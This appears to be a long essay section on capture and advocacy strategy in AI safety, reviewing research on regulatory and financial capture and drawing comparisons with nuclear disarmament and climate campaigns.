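Voters' preference for independent experts makes sense if working for a company distorts what people believe about it. Capture is the drift of a person's judgement towards the interests of the institution they were meant to check, and it can happen in three ways. The first is through money, because someone with a salary or shares at stake gains by thinking well of the company. The second is through social identity, because people tend to adopt the views of colleagues and friends. The third is through information, because someone who learns about a company's models only from the company will tend to worry about the risks the company emphasises, even if they have no friends there and aren't paid by it.

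The best studies of capture come from outside AI, mostly from law, medicine and financial regulation.

### Taking a side

Even a randomly assigned role can bias people. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They guessed what a judge had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then negotiated for small sums of money. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to reach a settlement more often than pairs who learned them afterwards.

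The likely reason, according to Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Across these experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award averaged almost twice the drivers', although both sides had the same facts and a reason to guess accurately.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the new data, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success.

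Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report that people they warned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Asking people instead to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent.

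That remedy may not work when the stakes are higher. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested it on 468 law students. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award but not in their views of a fair settlement. They also describe an earlier study in which the exercise did not help practising lawyers with real cases.

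Staff at AI companies often have to argue a side too, as OpenAI's training teams do when they write the case that a run is safe. Babcock's results suggest that the team should have to list the weaknesses in its own case, even though a colleague writes a dissent, because the exercise is meant to change the team's own judgement.

### Who pays for the research

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on money and research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

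The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who got the treatment. So a reader who checked each study for obvious flaws could miss the bias. A company might get favourable results by comparing its drug with a weak rival treatment, or by asking only questions whose answers it expects to like. It might also pay for trials of its most promising drugs, in which case some of the difference would not be bias.

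Partial independence from a sponsor may reduce bias. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the 303 trials that companies funded alone, and in 80 percent of the 106 they funded jointly with others. But 80 percent is still high, and the difference may arise because companies find partners for different kinds of trial.

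Sponsors don't always get flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal tests of cholesterol drugs. Nine of 19 sponsored studies were favourable, compared with 18 of 25 others, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results. By the same logic, an AI company's private tests of whether its model will leak customers' data may be less biased than the research it publishes to reassure a regulator.

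### Regulators looking for their next job

Critics use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people from a regulator to the industry it regulates. These people may be tempted to please a future employer while they still work for the public. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for this among patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom leave for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents. They linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

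Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to other firms in the same postal district, which suggests they were favouring nearby firms that might hire them. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents also seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

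These results are hard to explain innocently. The office allocates applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not easily have picked strong applications from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed were not. Even without a corrupt bargain, an examiner who hopes to work in a certain town may avoid annoying people there.

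By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, were tougher if they later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against it. If they had been currying favour with future employers, they should have been softer than colleagues who stayed. DeHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 accounting cases. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. Compared with those who joined a typical firm, those who joined one at the 75th percentile of specialisation had worked on cases with 28 percent higher damages and a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

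The probable reason is that defence firms want to hire lawyers who know how to win these cases, and winning them is the best way to show that. More able lawyers may also have won more cases and received better job offers, though the result held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for signs of ability. They found some evidence that lawyers were lenient if they were based in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

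Their data start when the SEC files a case, so an investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped would not appear. Michael Smallberg, who investigates the revolving door for a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he had seen contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any lawsuit. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC.

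The two professions differ in what a future employer wants and can see. An official who tests AI models and hopes for a job at an AI company can impress it by finding a dangerous flaw, because companies need that skill. The temptation to favour the company is probably greater in decisions that nobody outside will notice, such as which tests to skip or whether to tell a minister about an ambiguous result. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would remove the temptation, but as Tabakovic and Wollmann warn, it could also deter talented people from joining the government.

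### Friends, status and information

Social ties and status may shape judgement more than money does. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) tries to explain why American regulators let banks take such large risks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that light regulation served the public. Kwak argues that they were more likely to accept a view from people they saw as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

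He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but he or she actually worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff in the building. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same pull to identify with the company, even if they own no shares in it.

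Kwak draws on experiments in which people trusted members of their own group more, even when the groups were random. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. He adds that status can carry over from one subject to another, so that people listen to someone's political views because of an unrelated success. In AI, a researcher famous for building models may get more deference on whether the models are safe than skill at building them warrants.

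Dependence on information works differently because it can mislead even someone who feels no loyalty to the company supplying it. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea that companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material it lacks the means to check. The SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. An AI evaluator who can test only the model versions a company provides, using tools the company has chosen, is in a similar position.

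It is very hard to prove that any of this changed a particular decision. Regulators always have a respectable reason for what they do, and a friendship makes that reason easier to believe without replacing it. Kwak (2016) concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. His theory is plausible, and experiments make it more so, but the financial crisis doesn't confirm it, because bad results can follow from reasonable decisions.

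### Shares and silence at AI companies

Staff at frontier AI companies are exposed to all three routes. Much of their pay comes in shares, so if they concluded that their company should stop its main project, and it did, they would be poorer. 80,000 Hours notes that pay packages often reward people for staying, at least in the first few years, and that some employees stay longer than they think they should. A government or an independent evaluator may also hesitate to hire a former employee who still owns shares.

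Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. A listing lets staff see every day what their shares are worth, so bad news about safety could visibly cost them money. But it also lets them sell to anyone once the restrictions that usually follow a listing have ended. An employee who sells most of her shares keeps her salary and her friends at the company, but her savings depend much less on whether the company looks safe.

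Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, which affected what they said more than what they thought. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal, as 80,000 Hours explains, that the agreement existed. A public outcry ended the practice. Outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had signed, so we can learn very little about OpenAI from the silence of people who left before then.

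### Telling capture from honest persuasion

People who join an AI company may become less worried because they see unreleased models and safety work that outsiders don't. Staff may also have been less worried than outsiders before they joined, since the most alarmed people tend not to apply. A difference between the two groups is therefore not enough to show that pay or ownership shaped the staff's judgement.

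Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8 percent on average, and outside researchers put it at 20. If the staff had said 14 percent just before they joined, six points of the 12-point gap would come from who takes these jobs, and the other six would have appeared since. Now suppose that some outside evaluators who own no shares also began at 14 percent, and say 10 after seeing the same confidential evidence. The evidence could then explain four of the six points that appeared after the staff joined, leaving two for money and loyalty. Real evaluators, however, may have absorbed some loyalty too, or have seen only what the company chose to show them.

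No survey appears to have asked AI company staff and comparable outsiders the same questions before and after the staff were hired. Carlsmith published his estimate of the risk as he joined Anthropic, which provides a baseline for tracking his views, but few employees have done this. An anonymous survey of many recruits, repeated every year, would be far more useful. Anthropic's listing also offers a rough natural experiment. If staff who sell their shares become more critical of the company than similar colleagues who keep theirs, that would suggest that owning shares had influenced their views, though people who have already lost faith in the company may also be the first to sell.

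There are also less formal signs that someone has changed her mind because of the evidence. She should be able to name that evidence, and her views should sometimes shift against the company's interests as well as towards them. It would be suspicious if she consistently thought less of new safety measures that cost the company more.

### What staff and companies can do

Selling shares is the simplest way to reduce their financial influence on an employee's judgement. She can sell whenever the rules allow and spread the proceeds across other investments. Giving the shares to charity unsold is less effective, because she may still want their value to rise for the charity's sake. The company can help by letting staff sell regularly, by paying those who judge safety in cash rather than shares, and by never making earned pay depend on silence.

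An employee can also write down, before she starts, what would make her leave. "If the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because she will be judging recklessness after years among people she likes. "If it releases a model that has failed one of its own published tests" is much better. Writing the list before she starts is like reading the accident file before learning which side you are on. She could give the list to a friend outside the industry and agree to go through it together every six months, which would also keep her in touch with at least one person who doesn't depend on the company.

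These steps do less to reduce outside evaluators' dependence on companies for information. To reduce it, evaluators need to choose their own tests and see the raw results. Companies need to give this access to several groups, preferably ones that don't share an office or a funder.

### When funders choose the strategy

Advocates who refuse a company's money still need other funders. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published the classic study of how funders respond to a divided movement, tracing outside donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Donations to moderate groups such as the National Urban League rose steeply as other activists turned to Black Power and riots broke out in the cities. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had become more radical, lost most of its financial support.

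Haines concluded that radicals had frightened donors into funding moderates, a positive radical flank effect. This fits the bargaining explanation. But he had no comparison group. Donors may also have been rewarding moderates for their victories, or giving more because the country was richer and cared more about civil rights.

In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined foundation grants to the same movement. Foundations mostly reacted to protest that had started without them, and they favoured professional organisations with lawyers and paid staff over the groups that had protested. Jenkins and Eckert called this channelling. A foundation can do it by helping the groups it prefers to outgrow the others, without asking anyone to change their mind.

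Funders may also redirect a single organisation. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, did this to the NAACP, the leading US civil rights group. In the 1920s the NAACP's priority was to stop lynching and mob violence. The fund's leaders had other priorities, and because the NAACP needed their money, it moved towards lawsuits over education. Those lawsuits eventually led to a major victory, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis objects that the shift displaced a campaign to protect Black people's lives, which the NAACP had chosen for itself.

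AI safety is unusually exposed to this because a few donors supply so much of its money:

| Funder | Main source of money | Indication of scale | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Offered about $40 million in one 2025 call for technical research | Mainly research, policy work and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | About $34 million in its 2025 round | Research and some advocacy |
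| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million | Spends from that gift | Its own campaigns, and grants to others |
| AI company staff | Salaries and shares | No public total | Whatever each donor chooses |

Some of these donors have had a stake in the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it, though he later moved his holding into a nonprofit vehicle. These investments don't make their grants dishonest, and Tallinn has also signed calls for a pause. But a group that wants to campaign against Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether a donor's stake will count against its application. This concern will matter more as Anthropic's staff sell shares and donate the money, since many of them care about AI safety but few are likely to fund protests against the company.

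The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding rules on frontier models, closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that donors were funding far too much research and too little advocacy to put it to use. PauseAI has survived on volunteers and comparatively small donations, so it can say what it likes but can't hire many people.

Funders also have reasons unrelated to capture for not funding a group. American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying. Donors may think a group is badly run, or fear that it will harm everything else they support through a negative radical flank effect. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that controversial grants took up his time and energy and hurt his reputation, as well as costing money. Leicht reported that officials were already discounting advice they could trace to the main donors. One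 unpopular grantee could therefore damage dozens of others.

These reasons may be sound for each donor but still leave the field lopsided. If three large funders independently avoid confrontation, groups that use it will stay small, which may then look like evidence that confrontation doesn't work. A funder could guard against this by setting aside a fixed share of its budget for strategies it doubts and letting someone else choose the recipients.

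## Nuclear disarmament and climate change as historical comparisons

Nuclear and climate campaigners have tried both inside-game and outside-game strategies with far more people and money than AI campaigners have. Scientists advised presidents about the bomb, up to a million people rallied against it, and foundations committed more than a billion dollars to fighting climate change. These cases show how governments behaved over many years, which survey experiments can't. But the cases are few, much else changed at the same time, and many of the accounts come from people who took a side.

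A lesson from this history applies to AI only if AI resembles the earlier case in the factors that determined the outcome. Those are usually whether people could see the harm, whether a few people could stop it, whether anyone could check that a limit was being followed, and how much time there was.

### The scientists who built the bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tried to stop the government from using it on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or barren island. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome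 America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later, in 1949.

Their warning had no visible effect. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist James Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but Stimson's aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read either document. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

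Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition to President Truman. As the same museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that it go through official channels and didn't pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Few of the signers could keep working in the weapons industry after the war, and many could not get security clearance.

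Better access might not have been enough for these scientists. Four physicists had it, as members of a scientific panel that advised the government on the bomb, and they disagreed with Franck. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore point to eminent scientists who agreed with them.

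Franck and Szilard also had nothing to bargain with. The bomb was almost ready, the country was at war, and secrecy prevented them from telling the public. Under the earlier bargaining model, the government lost nothing by refusing them. Szilard had been much more persuasive in 1939, when he wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed encouraging the government to start work on a bomb.

AI company staff who appeal privately just before a decision may be too late, however good their argument, if a few leaders decide quickly and in secret, as Truman's advisers did. A company preparing to use a powerful model internally, before outsiders know it exists, would be in much the same position. AI staff are better placed in other ways, because they can join a rival company or sign public letters such as *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a public letter would have been a crime for Szilard's colleagues.

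### Fallout and the test ban

The public became involved nine years later. In March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The chemist Linus Pauling had already started an appeal for a ban on nuclear tests, which 11,000 scientists around the world signed within a few months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

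Other scientists worked on nuclear testing from inside the government. Burr and Montford (2003) trace this history through declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed health, but President Eisenhower's science advisers argued that tests should be limited and that a ban could be verified. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing and challenged the West to follow. Experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend its tests if the others did.

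The moratorium lasted nearly three years. Public alarm had helped bring it about but wasn't enough to sustain it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for world opinion complicated the talks until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962.

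Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped to restart the test ban talks. He was a protest leader who co-chaired SANE, the best-known American group campaigning against nuclear tests. But as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, President Kennedy also used him as a private envoy to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962 and six hours in April 1963. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and drafted a version of it. Kennedy's speech in June pleased Khrushchev, and negotiators agreed on a treaty within seven weeks. Cousins then organised the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

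The main obstacle had been inspection. Khrushchev would accept two or three visits a year to Soviet territory. The Americans had asked for eight to ten, though Kennedy might have settled for five. Inspectors were needed mainly to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

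The Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957, are often given part of the credit for the treaty. British Pugwash (2025) says that a 1962 meeting influenced it by developing the idea of sealed "black boxes" to monitor tests remotely. But the boxes were meant to help detect underground tests by recording seismic activity, and the treaty didn't cover underground tests. Any influence probably came through trust and familiarity between the scientists. The *History of Philanthropy literature review* reports that people closely involved in the negotiations did credit the conferences. The American branch wanted only $50,000 for 1963 and in most years managed on about half that, so Pugwash was very good value if it deserves even a small share of the credit.

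In *The Power of Protest* (2004), Wittner gives most of the credit to the public campaign. He cites Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who mainly credited the protest groups SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Their testimony is strong because neither man had an obvious reason to flatter protesters. But Burr and Montford show that the leaders had other motives. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop China. Khrushchev wanted to isolate China and worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them both.

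Public opinion probably had most influence on what the treaty covered. It removed the fallout that frightened parents but allowed the military to keep testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included continued underground tests, which became routine. The New York Review of Books later called the treaty "a bonanza for the military". In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) describes it as an environmental treaty, not an arms control treaty. The treaty still mattered a great deal for public health. A tentative official study found that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone.

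AI campaigners could win a similar partial victory. A law on scams or children's chatbots might satisfy voters who worry about those harms without restricting the training of frontier models. This is possible only if the visible harms can be addressed separately from the catastrophic ones, which seems true of AI. The comparison is weaker on verification. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from a distance, but nobody outside an AI company can reliably detect that it is training or using a dangerous model.

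Von Hippel gives another example of experts and the public wanting the same thing for different reasons. In the late 1960s the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptor missiles in the suburbs of big cities, and residents objected to living near them. He says Congress started listening only then to scientists who had been explaining that an enemy could easily defeat the system. Meanwhile, American scientists were persuading their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would make things worse, and the two governments agreed to limit them in 1972.

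Local opponents of AI data centres might give AI safety experts a similar opening, although an AI company can move a data centre to another state or country and train the same model there. The missile interceptors, by contrast, had to be near the cities they defended, so local opposition threatened the whole system.

### The freeze campaign

By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union were planning a new generation of missiles. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how carefully her allies tried to make the proposal respectable. They put their headquarters in St Louis, far from the usual centres of protest, and started with town meetings and local ballots. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze supported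 it. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and polls found that about 72 percent of Americans supported it.

Congress was harder to win over. *The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, recounts that the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a non-binding freeze resolution in August 1982. The House passed one in May 1983, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The Senate then set the proposal aside. When campaigners began asking Congress to stop funding tests of new weapons, they lost supporters, because members could no longer vote for both a freeze and the new MX missile.

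President Reagan's administration took the campaign seriously. It set up a group of officials from several departments to oppose it, and Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start it. But he also began to sound more like the protesters, and later he negotiated with the Soviet Union. The order of events matters to the argument over why:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", removing all medium-range missiles from Europe |
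| April 1982 | Reagan starts saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| June 1982 | The New York rally |
| August 1982 | The House rejects a freeze by 204 votes to 202 |
| May 1983 | The House passes a much-amended freeze by 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | The Senate sets the freeze aside by 58 to 40, and Reagan privately suggests abolishing nuclear weapons |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election easily |
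| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles |

Wittner argues that protest forced Reagan to change, and points out that the change began before Gorbachev came to power. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also argues that American activists helped push presidents into arms talks, partly by changing what was politically safe in Congress and at elections. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks more at the Soviet side. It argues that Soviet scientists brought the ideas of Western scientists they knew to the Soviet leadership, and had the most influence when a leader was willing to listen. Gorbachev met Western activists often and said that their ideas had influenced him.

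Some historians think that Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to rescue a failing economy and would have sought a deal whatever Western protesters did. Others argue that Reagan's build-up convinced the Soviet leadership that it couldn't win an arms race, and that the missiles NATO deployed in Europe in 1983, despite huge protests, gave the West something to trade. Peterson (2011) observes in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan mostly play down the nuclear freeze movement, while former members wrote much of the movement's history.

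No single explanation fits all the dates. Gorbachev took power in 1985, so he can't have influenced what Reagan said in 1982. The freeze campaign can't fully explain the treaty Reagan signed in 1987, because by then it had lost in the Senate and faded from the news. Reagan may also have hated nuclear weapons all along, as his biographer Paul Lettow argues. The campaign probably made him offer more, and sooner, than he would have otherwise, but the treaties also needed a Soviet leader who would accept.

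The zero option shows how this could happen. The administration proposed it partly to quiet protesters in Europe. History News Network reports that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told an activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Hardliners tolerated the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. When Gorbachev accepted, several of them were appalled, but withdrawing the offer would have been a political disaster. "We had to take yes for an answer," said Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency.

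An insincere promise can therefore become binding if it depends on a condition that somebody later meets. Some AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. Campaigners who suspect this is only public relations still have reason to get the companies to state exactly what they would do and under what conditions, and then to press the rivals to meet those conditions. This approach worked for missiles because two leaders could reach an agreement and inspectors could count the missiles. An agreement on AI would have to include more companies and governments, and software is much easier to hide or copy than a missile.

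Outside experts have sometimes made a limit easier to check. In 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group to verify that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. American seismologists set up their instruments about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel recalls that a congressman held up their first recording in the House, which voted that summer to join the moratorium. Congress stopped American tests in 1992. Evaluators working inside AI companies could play a similar part, but a company can choose what they see, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground regardless of what the testing country wants.

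A later campaign by activists and non-nuclear governments tried to do without the nuclear powers. In 2017 it persuaded 122 countries to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty hasn't removed a single warhead so far. Its supporters hope that it will slowly make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for landmines. An AI treaty without the United States and China, where nearly all the leading companies are based, would probably do little to reduce the risk. It might do more if the countries that signed it controlled something the companies needed. The chip industry, for instance, depends on machines made in the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. In 1945 Franck's committee similarly suggested controlling nuclear weapons by rationing uranium ore.

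### The climate bill that failed

American environmental groups made one of the largest bets ever on the inside game in 2007, when some of them joined large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership to write a "cap-and-trade" law, which would limit carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) explains in *Naming the Problem* why the plan seemed good. Both presidential candidates in 2008 had supported cap-and-trade, and business backing was supposed to win over Republicans. The House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate Democratic leader gave up because he couldn't get close to the 60 votes he needed.

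Skocpol thinks the bargain was lopsided. A company could negotiate for the best possible terms inside the partnership while also belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups, however, had promised to support whatever the partnership agreed, so they kept making concessions and couldn't campaign for anything stronger. When their business partners failed to deliver votes in the Senate, they had no organised supporters around the country to take over.

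Supporters of the cap-and-trade bill spent heavily on publicity. One campaign spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate and sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. But the advertisements referred vaguely to green jobs, while opponents warned families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a poll just before the House vote, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what cap and trade meant.

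Skocpol compares this with President Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had spent two years organising across the country on a budget of $47 million, far less than climate campaigners had. It attacked insurance companies and demanded a government-run insurance plan as an alternative to private ones. When it became clear that the Senate wouldn't pass that plan, the coalition dropped the demand and kept pushing Democrats to vote for the rest of the bill. It acted as the bargaining model requires, by helping members of Congress who gave it most of what it wanted instead of continuing to attack them.

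The simplest rival explanation for the bill's failure is the recession, as in the political scientist Judith Layzer's study *Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda*. Many environmentalists blame Obama for putting health reform first. Skocpol points out that these excuses conflict, since the first implies that the bill was hopeless and the second that a little more leadership would have passed it. She also argues that the recession can't be a sufficient explanation, because health reform passed during it.

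That comparison is weaker than it looks. Health reform offered insurance to more than 30 million people, while cap and trade worked by making energy from fossil fuels more expensive, which is much harder to sell to people who are afraid of losing their jobs. Democrats from coal states had particular reasons to oppose cap and trade, and the health bill's supporters used a special procedure that let the final compromises pass the Senate with a simple majority. Most of the Washington insiders whom Skocpol interviewed about health reform thought the outside coalition had made little difference. Her evidence shows fairly well that the climate groups had no second plan when their inside deal failed, but not that a better grassroots campaign would have won 60 votes.

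An AI safety group that negotiates a bill with AI companies runs the same risk. A company can endorse the bill while its executives or trade association pay to defeat the politicians behind it. To avoid getting stuck, the group could agree in advance that it may oppose the bill if the companies don't help pass it, or leave another group free to demand more. This advice assumes the companies can block a law, which seems likely in the US Senate.

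There are also reasons to expect a deal on AI to be easier. Rules for frontier models directly affect a handful of companies, while a limit on carbon raises costs for nearly every household. The parties are also much closer on AI than they were on the environment. On a 100-point scale of environmental voting, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. If the parties divide over AI in the same way, a deal that looks possible now could become impossible within a few years.

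### Divestment and the terms of debate

According to Christianity Today's *Who's Radical?* (2014), the failure of the bill and of the United Nations climate talks in Copenhagen in December 2009 convinced the writer Bill McKibben that scientific papers would never compete with the oil industry's money. In 2012 he declared the industry "Public Enemy Number One" and, with his group 350.org, urged universities to sell their shares in it. Few did in the first five years, and the share prices of the big oil companies hardly moved.

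But the campaign may have changed how people argued about climate change. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to map the topics in 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They published the full study in 2019 and summarise it in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. As divestment spread through the news, less radical ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention. Business papers began to discuss "stranded assets", oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments acted on climate change. Investors and the governor of the Bank of England also discussed these assets as a financial risk.

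This is some evidence that a radical demand can slowly shift the Overton window, an effect that Simpson's single-session experiments could not have detected. But the study can't show that McKibben caused the shift. Governments were preparing for the Paris climate agreement in those years, and the research group Carbon Tracker had published its work on "unburnable carbon" in 2011. McKibben drew on that work, so influence ran in both directions. Schifeling and Hoffman also found that Naomi Klein's more radical attack on capitalism had far less effect on the debate, so radicalism alone wasn't enough.

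McKibben's demand spread because other people could restate it in terms of their own concerns. Investors, for example, could estimate how much oil a company owned and how much the world could burn without exceeding a given temperature. Campaigners who want a halt to frontier AI would need other groups to do the same, perhaps insurers or shareholders who fear huge legal claims. But scientists have no agreed figure for how much more AI development would be safe, so an investor would struggle to estimate what a halt would cost or when it might happen.

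### Annoying people about insulation

In September 2021 a small British group called Insulate Britain began blocking motorways to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. People hated the roadblocks, and the group later announced that it had failed. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits the protests with massively raising the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress on policy.

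This fits the experiments in which people disliked a protest but started to see its subject as important, and the small gain for Friends of the Earth in the Just Stop Oil survey. But gas prices were rising steeply in the same months, and they jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. People who couldn't afford to heat their homes had good reason to think about insulation even without the protests. The blockades probably explain the burst of news coverage in autumn 2021 better than they explain any policy that followed.

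Insulation was also an unusually easy demand to make, because a driver stuck behind a roadblock might still want a warmer house and a smaller bill. AI protesters who copied these tactics would need a demand that appeals even to people infuriated by the protest. Independent safety tests before a model's release might work, but a halt to frontier training offers the driver no visible benefit and might take away a tool she likes.

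### From a sit-in to a law, and part of the way back

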